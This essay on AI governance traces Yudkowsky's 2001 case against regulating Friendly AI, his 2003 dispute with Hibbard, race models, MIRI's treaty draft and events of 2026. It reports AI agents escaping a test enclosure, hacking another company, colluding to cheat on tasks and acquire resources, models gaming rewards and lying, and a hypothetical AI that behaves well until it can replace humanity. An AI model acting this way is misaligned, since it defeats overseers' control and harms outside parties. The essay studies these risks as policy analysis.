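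Yudkowsky's second example concerned the programmers' honesty with themselves. They would teach the AI by telling it what they believed and why. If they told it that a rule protected the public when they had adopted the rule to please a customer, the AI might later discover this and begin to doubt everything else they had taught it. He called this a philosophical crisis. A law could prevent one only if inspectors could detect rationalisations that the programmers had not noticed themselves.

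Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring modular code. A modular program has parts with separate jobs, so a programmer can change one without breaking the others. Programmers who understand the idea will try to write this way without a law, and can learn to do it better from books and teachers. But a programmer who doesn't understand it could satisfy an inspector who counted files by splitting a tangled program into fifty files that still depend on each other's inner workings. AI had a long history of similarly superficial resemblances. Some developers, he wrote, advertised their systems as having the same architecture as the human brain, though the systems' neurons could not compete with an earthworm's.

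The contrast with Foresight is less sharp than he made it. The Foresight rule he picked was one of the easiest to test. Another rule merely "discouraged" evolution, and no inspector could have enforced it. Some of his own safeguards would also have been easy to test. An inspector could check an improvements counter, for instance, by pushing the count past its limit and seeing whether the program stopped.

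Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose compliance a court could verify objectively. Few safety laws could pass such a test. Police can measure a car's speed, and a speed limit makes crashes rarer, but it does not guarantee that nobody will crash. Even if no law can guarantee Friendliness, some law might still make an unFriendly AI less likely. Yudkowsky also objected on ethical grounds that the argument "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working once a second person makes it.

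He wanted informal pressure instead, from people who understood the theory and were free to judge how well a project was doing. Lists of features, test problems and measures of performance would help them but could not replace their judgement. This required outsiders to know what a project was doing. The institute planned to have an adviser to companies, the Friendship Evangelist, who would have known but would have promised to tell nobody, so most of the pressure would have had to come from that one person.

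### Relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the word "we" in Joy's claim that we must relinquish the dangerous technologies. He replied that humanity was not united enough to make that decision, and that if it could jointly give up AI, it could end world hunger even more easily. He suggested that the world first give up nuclear weapons as a trial run, as they have few or no civilian uses.

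Yudkowsky thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep improving, bringing AI within reach of governments that ignored the policy, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone programmer in a basement. Foresight had made a similar argument about a nearly complete ban on nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky added that the number of possible evaders would grow. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion and the price halves every two years. After 20 years the computer costs about $1 million, which a small company can afford. After 40 years it costs about $1,000.

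He expected a failed ban to be worse than none. It would hide AI research from the public, stop universities from teaching the theory of Friendliness and leave the lead to those who cared least about Friendliness. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban could do harm by spreading the idea that AI was evil, making it harder for people to accept that an AI could be an ally. He doubted that campaigners would notice these effects, because people who flinch from a danger tend not to plan for its arriving anyway. That may explain why bans appeal to people, but it isn't evidence about whether a ban could work.

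Selective support means speeding up the technology one prefers. A law has no effect until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, but selective support helps from the first donation or hour of work, and each further supporter adds to the effect. The Singularity Institute followed this strategy by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt safeguards and spreading CFAI as widely as it could.

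Yudkowsky concluded that selective support, either through the institute or independently, was the most effective thing an interested person could do. He had an obvious stake in that conclusion. The strategy also carries a risk he did not discuss in the policy chapter. Money and ideas meant for Friendly AI can speed up AI in general, because a rival can copy a discovery about intelligence and leave out the safeguards. And if several groups each consider themselves the safest, selective support gives each of them a reason to go faster.

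### Ten projects but not a hundred

Without law, a careful project has to keep up with careless ones. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. A rival that skipped Friendliness would then save at most about 9 per cent of the total work (100 hours out of every 1,100). Differences in funding or talent could easily matter more.

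This estimate depended on the available computing power. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build AI as a line on a graph, far above human level in 2001 but slowly falling as computers improved. Below the line was a peak for each of the best projects, and AI would arrive when the line touched the tallest peak. If the line kept falling, less able teams could build AI too. Eventually any good programmer might be able to build one, and with enough computing power someone might create one by accident.

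He thought inventing a theory of Friendliness would remain just as difficult, because it was a problem of architecture and understanding that faster computers would not obviously ease. He therefore thought it best to create Friendly AI soon after AI became feasible. But he was assuming that a delay would help computers more than the theory. People can make progress on a problem even if it gets no easier, so a delay would be useful if it slowed the building of AI and gave researchers time to work on Friendliness.

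With abundant computing power, programmers could let competing variants of an AI evolve instead of designing one by hand, a method Yudkowsky called directed evolution. He thought Friendliness would be somewhat harder to achieve this way. It could also become the largest part of the programmers' work, since evolution would do most of the rest. A project that cheated by skipping Friendliness would then finish first. Under those conditions, he wrote, humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

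He gave no calculation, but an invented figure shows why the number of projects matters. Suppose each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying with the guidelines, and a single failure to comply is enough to cause disaster. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of projects, so it falls with each project added.

| Leading projects | All comply, if each does so with probability 0.95 | All comply, if each does so with probability 0.99 |
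|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

If each project has a 95 per cent chance of complying, ten projects would probably all comply, but the roughly 40 per cent chance of disaster is still too high. A hundred projects would almost certainly not all comply. For a hundred to be as safe as ten, each would need a 99.5 per cent chance.

The projects might not decide independently. If all of them followed one professional norm that held with a probability of 0.95, a hundred projects would be as safe as ten. This is a good reason to teach Friendliness to the whole field, as Yudkowsky wanted. But projects that share a theory will also share its mistakes, and he worried about an academic community that became fixated on one theory.

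The race argument also weakens his case against regulation. He thought a review board could do good only if it was more competent than the project it reviewed. The more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one is less competent than the board, so law would be most useful where informal pressure was most likely to fail.

Competition also limited his safeguards. A controlled ascent, the pause in which programmers catch up with a self-improving AI, had to be short enough that a careless rival didn't take the lead. A project two years ahead could pause for several months, but one two weeks ahead could hardly pause at all.

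Later theorists dropped the assumption that safety barely slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, in which higher safety always slows a team down. Each team has a reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning, and its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs.

### The race as companies run it in 2026

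In 2026 companies build AI by training neural networks, whereas Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's goals in code. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers to improve the network's performance. No part of the program is a goal system into which programmers could put causal validity semantics. The nearest method in CFAI is directed evolution, though training usually improves one network in small steps instead of breeding many variants. The resemblance matters because Yudkowsky withdrew his tenfold estimate for AI produced by evolution with abundant computing power.

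The premise that the ablest researchers lead is now only partly true. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers and $2.9 billion on staff. Computing made up about 70 per cent of the total. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, research computing cost between two and a half and three times as much as staff. Leading companies still pay heavily for talent, but a talented team without their money cannot train models of the same size.

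Yudkowsky wrote that if funding came to matter much more than intelligence, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Researchers still have no complete theory. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written by someone who works on the problem, doubts that one clever idea would complete it and calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend. If such methods succeed, they will disprove Yudkowsky's premise that computing power does not help Friendliness. That premise is in doubt for now, but his related premise that more computing power makes AI easier to build has held up well.

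Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. This would put the ratio between the two well above ten to one, but it shows only how little companies choose to spend on safety. To support Yudkowsky's tenfold estimate, someone would have to show that so little was enough.

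The estimate also counted hours of work, but a race depends on elapsed time. A safety test that takes a few people little work can still delay a product by months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. It found limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reduced the race to a simple game and found that players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Yudkowsky had worried mainly about one cheat among many careful projects, but this result suggests that careful developers may become less careful when they fall behind.

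*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that separates the effect of safety effort from the effect of time. In the model, each company spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and 5 per cent on safety, which happens to be Yudkowsky's ratio of ten to one. Safety knowledge also builds up month by month, so going slowly is useful in itself. Three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to spend 25 per cent on safety, the chance would fall only to about 54 per cent, partly because they would race harder. A shared limit on research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent.

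These are illustrations, not forecasts, and Gan borrowed the 75 per cent assumption from another group's scenario. But the comparison shows, as Yudkowsky's argument did not, that a project cannot make up for haste by hiring a few more safety programmers if safety mostly takes time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a related result for two firms, finding that racing remains a possible outcome even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can possibly advance.

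The number of AI projects in 2026 looks closer to ten than to a hundred. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing power of five of the largest developers, and Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. The high cost of training has kept the number of leading developers small, which Yudkowsky did not foresee when he pictured the programmer in a basement.

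*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 programmes in 37 countries working toward artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes had no hope of leading. But they may not stay far behind, since Epoch AI projects that by 2030 developers will have trained tens to hundreds of models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. Many people can also use an advanced model without training one. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best downloadable model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

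Having only a few leading companies may not be safe either. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. More rivals make each company race harder, because each bears less of the danger it creates and has more competitors to beat. This is a problem for selective support, because a group that founds a third leading company to do the work more safely may make the other two less careful.

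American policy nevertheless relies on voluntary restraint. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord resembles the informal pressure that Yudkowsky preferred, though nothing suggests that its drafters had CFAI in mind. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord does not slow the race, and one company's restraint does little because its rivals only partly match it.

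### Conduct that a court can examine

Yudkowsky's premise about verification holds for an AI's inner goals, and it holds more strongly now that AIs are trained. He thought an inspector could at least look for the right features in the code. In a trained network, an inspector finds billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually, and cannot tell from good behaviour during a test why the AI behaved well.

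The premise is a much weaker argument against laws about what developers do. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked the company for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for the tests, used a flawed enclosure and missed earlier signs of escape. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

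The state has yet to prove these allegations, but a court can examine them with ordinary evidence, without deciding what the agents wanted. Logs can show when the agents got out, and staff can testify about who was watching. In its complaint, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack a foreseeable result of the company's choices.

The case also shows how much a court depends on access to information. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of every incident. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. Proving how a company behaved would still not prove that its AI was Friendly, because the company could contain and monitor the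 AI perfectly and fail to give it good goals.

### Chips and the return of relinquishment

Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about relinquishment, which he called implausible to the point of impossibility in 2001. He told the New York Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, that he would consider his recent book a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, has drafted such a treaty.

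MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, which its staff published in November 2025, begins with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI by present methods. The treaty would ban any training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with over ten times that many, so the ban would prohibit what leading companies routinely do. Inspectors would monitor smaller training runs, down to 10^22 operations.

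The draft relies on the fact that a few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes. Governments could watch these companies and require anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips, worth roughly $500,000 in total, to move them to monitored sites. In 2001 Yudkowsky had assumed that no ban could stop computers from improving. That premise no longer holds for the largest AI projects, because their hardware is expensive, hard to hide and hard to make.

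His argument about falling costs still applies, however. MIRI expects better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the hardware needed for a dangerous AI. It therefore also proposes to restrict some research, which is much harder to monitor than a chip factory. The threshold of 16 chips is already about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

The trial run that Yudkowsky asked for, a world without nuclear weapons, never happened. One of the models for MIRI's draft agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has the more modest aim of stopping nuclear weapons from spreading while some countries keep theirs. Yudkowsky's objection to Joy's "we" remains the hardest to answer. The draft would need the United States and China to act together, and MIRI does not expect them to adopt it without years of smaller agreements first. It would allow sanctions against countries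 or groups that kept building superintelligence and, as a last resort, military attacks on their facilities.

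## The 2003 dispute over whether guidelines could replace regulation

Twenty-two years before MIRI drafted its treaty, the Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard told the institute that AI would not be safe without law. He posted a critique of CFAI and the SIAI Guidelines to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003. Yudkowsky replied just after midnight, and they argued for the rest of the month. Hibbard's critique began with the passage in which Yudkowsky predicted that Congress would adopt "completely unworkable" rules. He cited it as section 4.2.1 of CFAI, its number in the older web version, but it is section 6.2.1 in MIRI's later PDF edition.

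### Greed or accident

Yudkowsky had relied on the ablest researchers to lead the field and to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard answered that the most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and that these owners, rather than researchers, would choose what the AIs valued. A corporation would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. A well-meaning researcher could not prevent this by making the key discovery first, because wealthy organisations would read the published work, hire its author or buy the results. A government might seize the work, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

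Hibbard most feared AIs that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Only a large organisation could afford to run them. The public generally protects itself from powerful organisations through political movements and elected governments, and Hibbard cited the rules on unsafe cars, household chemicals and pollution as examples. He wanted a similar movement for safe AI, and an agency to monitor developers and enforce regulations.

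Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong danger. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that giving an AI any chosen set of values is extremely hard. Anyone who could do it could also give the AI values that represented humanity fairly, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would settle for something as "small and mean" as profit. Without that ability, developers would get an AI that did something nobody intended, so a company and a government competing to set an AI's values would be "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

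His argument depends on skilled people also being fair, and he gave little reason to expect that. Engineers who thoroughly understand a weapon still build it for whoever employs them. His claim that unskilled people would fail was stronger, but it doesn't make their motives irrelevant, because an owner who wants profit has a reason to hurry, and haste causes accidents. Hibbard made nearly the same point later that month, when he wrote that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety "for mildly selfish motives".

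### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Hibbard disagreed about politics because they had different ideas of what AI would be like. He listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposals and rejected them all. Hibbard answered on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means understanding long-term effects |
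| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on computers and on algorithms, and powerful organisations will obtain the algorithms |
| There will be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He never said this; his book discusses how to train young AIs and how AI will evolve |
| Anyone can give an AI any morality they like | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
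| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People expect officials to do this for nuclear plants; it won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and society has more to lose from the builders' selfishness than from their incompetence | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

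Hibbard had not claimed that AI morality was easy, so part of the list did not apply to his argument. But his argument did require officials who could judge a design. He first answered that AI would be unsafe without them, which is a reason to want competent inspectors but no evidence that anyone could train them.

On 26 May he improved this answer by placing the burden of proof on designers. An inspector could then refuse any design whose makers failed to convince him, without needing to understand every design. He added that some government employees were very smart, like those who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Inspectors would still have to guard against persuasive designers who were wrong.

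Ben Goertzel, who had praised CFAI in 2001, thought the main disagreement was about speed. A hard takeoff would leave officials no time to act, but gradual improvement would give regulation and peer review a chance to work. Goertzel expected something in between and did not find that reassuring. Hibbard thought intelligent machines could be decades away, and the Singularity years or decades after that. He argued that no current research was making real progress on connecting words to experience. For example, to reason intelligently about horses, a machine must connect the word with their sight, sound, smell and touch. It would then need long experience to acquire good judgement, as people do.

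Because of this timetable, Hibbard conceded that regulation would be "counter-productive" while researchers had nothing approaching real intelligence. The two men therefore agreed that Congress should not regulate AI research in 2003. They disagreed about whether it should do so later, and whether it would have time.

### Guidelines that only experts could use

Hibbard also complained that the SIAI Guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself and then claim to comply. Yudkowsky called CFAI "confessedly incomplete". To finish the theory, he would have to describe it entirely in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and the computations it could perform. He did not think anyone should expect all that from a small set of guidelines.

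He also did not think closing the loopholes would help, because he had never meant the guidelines to bind unwilling programmers. He would be astonished if he could teach the method even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly and spent a lot of time on it. He saw little or no hope for those who were "vaguely interested and casually agreeable".

He could imagine rules so simple that someone with no real understanding of intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them, and they might be impossible. None of the guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researcher understood enough "to have written the same guidelines from scratch".

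In 2001 Yudkowsky had addressed the recommendations to AI projects in general, but he now conceded that a company could follow every one of them and still not be safe. He had no AI equivalent of Foresight's rule about artificial fuel for replicators. A builder can obey that rule without being clever enough to have invented it, because the fuel limits the machine whether or not the builder understands why.

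Guidelines can still be useful to people who understand them, just as a checklist can stop a trained pilot from forgetting the landing gear even though it can't teach a passenger to fly. But guidelines that work only for experts cannot replace law, because law also has to restrain people who are ignorant, careless or unwilling. Yudkowsky rejected law because he thought it would fail with those people too.

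### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May, Yudkowsky issued a challenge: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to make a safe Singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met the challenge. Hibbard replied three days later, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

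Hibbard's one-sentence rule required any machine that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the reward it learns to seek. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would be the reward. He guessed that N might be 10^15, which was 25 times the speed of the computing centre he gave as an example of where AI would probably first appear. Most weather models would be exempt because they don't learn, and the operators of other harmless systems could apply for exemptions.

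Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. The stricter one would allow only a government project to build learning machines above the limit. The other would also license companies to build them, with inspectors working inside their design teams.

In both cases the authorities would watch the hardware. Chips were far more widespread than the factories that made them, so governments could require manufacturers to build a check into every powerful chip. If the limit, N, were 10^15 operations a second, a powerful chip might be one that performed 10^12. A thousand of these working closely together would reach the limit and shut down unless they had an inspection certificate. Police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some will take bribes or quarrel. Treaties would ban military use of machines above the limit, and an international body like the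 one that inspects nuclear plants would coordinate the inspections.

Hibbard also listed events that could upset the plan. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build an enormously fast computer, or a program might reach human-level intelligence on a machine far below the limit.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI built to this rule would kill everyone. He said its goal "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", a line Hibbard quoted back to him. The AI's reward depends on what the recognition program classes as happy. The matter in one human body could make trillions of microscopic smiling dolls. If each doll earned the same reward as a contented person, an AI that could build them would gain far more by replacing people than by pleasing them. Until it could, pleasing people would be its best plan, and its builders would see nothing wrong.

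Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would not behave like this. A baby first loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, these simple values grow into a rich understanding of her. An intelligent AI would similarly learn that people are happy when they have families, food, freedom and friends. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

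This explains how an AI would learn to tell a person from a doll. It does not show that the AI would care about the difference, and Hibbard had written four days earlier that "Values and intelligence are independent." His better argument was that Yudkowsky's objection applies to any value defined by something a machine can observe, and that the institute's own theory avoided it only by leaving its supergoal undefined, which let designers interpret that goal as they liked. In June 2006 the two were still arguing about whether the problem affected reinforcement learning in general.

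Hibbard had met half of the challenge. A government could have used the speed limit, the chip checks and the inspectors to enforce a better rule, since they did not depend on the happiness clause. But the rule he chose might have made the Singularity more dangerous.

Yudkowsky took the draft as a sample of what politicians would produce. He wrote that democracy had "known bugs" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thought that people should consent to such a large change through their elected governments. He told readers to decide whether to trust their representatives or the institute. Yudkowsky said that if he were in the habit of promoting regulations, he would ban Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. Hibbard answered that the ban would bring safety "by eliminating intelligence".

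### How the SIAI Guidelines lapsed

The theory behind the SIAI Guidelines changed in 2004, when *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* updated CFAI. Yudkowsky now proposed that an AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. To help Fred, one must consider what he would choose if he knew this. The AI would make similar inferences about everyone and look for wishes they shared. The whole procedure could then be replaced with a better one if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored it. Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days and announced in the text that the essay was already obsolete.

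Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, was pleased that the undefined terms were gone but thought Yudkowsky was still ignoring politics. Yudkowsky had advised readers not to fight over whose values an AI should have. He wrote that terrorists who programmed an AI would destroy the world in the same way as well-meaning university researchers, and that the researchers were far more likely to do it first.

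Hibbard concluded that the institute's only plan was to build AI before anyone else. He doubted that it could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government, or that the US government would let it keep the result. In 1977 the government had silenced George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device. Hibbard also pointed out that people's extrapolated wishes might never agree. The institute's AI might then decline to go further, but this would not stop someone else from building a careless one.

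In May 2006 he complained, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, that an upcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation. The same day he sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, in which he asked how anyone would enforce the institute's design except through government, if the institute did not intend to take over the world before governments could react.

On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including CFAI and the SIAI Guidelines, as the work of "a different person" whose opinions he does not share. In January 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum he founded, assessed CFAI chapter by chapter in *How much of Eliezer's 2001 FAI document is still advocated?* The contributor called the policy chapter "mostly wrong" but gave no reasons. In a later discussion, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one participant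 said it was simplest to call the book obsolete, because extrapolated volition had largely replaced it. Others still recommended it, partly because it made more specific suggestions than most writing on machine ethics.

In 2012 another contributor proposed, in *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, that the institute recommend safer lines of work to AI researchers, who might be more willing to change direction than to quit. Someone replied that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was believed to be preparing something similar. Neither of them mentioned the SIAI Guidelines, published eleven years earlier.

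### From guidelines to an enforced halt

In 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AIs. Business Insider reported that Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go far enough. In his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown, and wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

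MIRI changed its strategy in 2024 and now tries to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt is necessary. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds such an AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder). MIRI's staff also compared four ways of governing AI and reported in *Announcing* (2026) that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

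*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, which has more in common with Hibbard's 2003 email than with the SIAI Guidelines.

| | Hibbard's draft, 2003 | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Learning machines that perform about 10^15 operations a second | Training runs that use more than 10^24 operations in total |
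| Above the limit | A government project, and perhaps licensed companies | Nothing |
| Chips | A built-in check, or sale only to inspected centres | More than 16 advanced chips only at monitored sites, with built-in checks to follow |
| Finding secret projects | Computer use, informers | Supply chains, power use, spies, interviews, whistleblowers |
| International control | Treaties and an inspection body | A coalition led by the United States and China |
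| Duration | Until the Singularity | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades |

Nothing suggests that MIRI's staff used Hibbard's draft. Anyone who wants to police AI is likely to begin with large computers, because inspectors can find them. Hibbard's limit applies to speed and MIRI's to total operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need more than 30 years to perform 10^24 operations. But his limit was a guess, and ordinary hardware has since reached it. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the low precision common in AI training. Hibbard's rule would therefore apply to one chip, while MIRI would let anyone own sixteen without monitoring.

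Yudkowsky reversed his policy but kept much of the reasoning behind it. He still expects people to cause the disaster by accident, and his colleagues still doubt that officials can recognise a safe design. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". While Yudkowsky expected able researchers to solve the problem in time, he could argue that officials would only get in their way, but MIRI no longer expects researchers to succeed in time. A halt also avoids his old objection about verification, because inspectors can count chips and operations without knowing an AI's goals.

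Hibbard had not asked for a halt. In 2003 he thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits of AI and outlaws would build it anyway. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed agreement, and that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

MIRI now also appeals to public consent, as Hibbard did. Its chief executive said of a campaign launched in November 2026 that "the public never agreed to the risks". The LessWrong user rcc quotes the remark in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) and complains that the campaign never defines superintelligence.

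### Who was right, by the evidence of 2026

Yudkowsky warned in 2003 that people who did not understand intelligence might still create AI by brute force, given "truly insane amounts of computing power". Companies now train neural networks in a similar way, without fully understanding them. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice.

He also has good evidence that accidents are a real danger. In their retrospective on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. But California, in its lawsuit, blames OpenAI's choices, including the removal of safeguards. If the state proves its case, the hacking will also support Hibbard's expectation that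 organisations would compromise safety for their own benefit.

The problem Yudkowsky saw in the happiness rule has since appeared in a milder form. Scher and colleagues cite models that find unintended ways to earn their rewards, and that lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. No AI has yet been powerful enough to test the extreme case, in which an AI behaves well until it can replace humanity. Hibbard was right that a learning machine would develop a rich concept of human happiness, since current models can easily explain why a smiling doll is not a happy person. Researchers still dispute whether that knowledge would guide a far more capable AI.

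Hibbard was right about ownership, since a few wealthy companies control the most powerful AIs. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's research computing in 2025 cost nearly as much as the $5 billion computer he imagined. The small gap between the best closed and downloadable models suggests he was also right that important algorithms would not stay secret for long.

Hibbard predicted that governments would want AI to serve their own power. Recent events support that prediction but also weaken his remedy. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a national security threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. An elected government was punishing a company for its restraint. Hibbard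 had counted on a strong public movement to keep the government honest, but no movement has yet gained that much influence. Anthropic's refusal also put its business at risk, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that corporations would build AI for profit alone.

The argument about speed remains open. Hibbard's guess that intelligent machines might be decades away was reasonable, and AI has so far improved step by step in several companies at once. But those companies now use AI to improve AI. According to the newsletter issue *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic warned investors early in November 2026 that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress". On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met that definition, based on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed. If progress speeds up that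 much, governments will have less time to react than Hibbard assumed.

He had predicted that politicians would react if they had time, and some have begun to. His 2003 critique mentioned testimony before one of Congressman Brad Sherman's committees. In January 2026 Sherman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress. In September world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but asked for practical solutions. Some AI developers also want legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a five-part plan for it, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197*. But Senator Bernie Sanders told a forum in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat to humanity, and no government has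 adopted the halt that Yudkowsky now wants.

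## Company pledges made to governments in 2023 and 2024

The White House secured commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets of pledges were voluntary, like the Foresight guidelines of 2000 and the Friendly AI guidelines of 2001. But this time most of the leading developers signed, so outsiders could later ask whether they had kept their commitments.

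### Eight promises to the White House

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a government fact sheet archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In September the White House (2023) announced eight more.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of eight company promises. Companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and would share information about risks with each other and governments. They would protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained network, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish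 reports on what each major model could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's list of things for companies to test included whether a model could copy itself, or "self-replicate". The Foresight Nanotechnology Guidelines were meant to forbid replicators that could copy themselves outdoors. The White House text does not forbid the ability or specify what a company should do after finding it.

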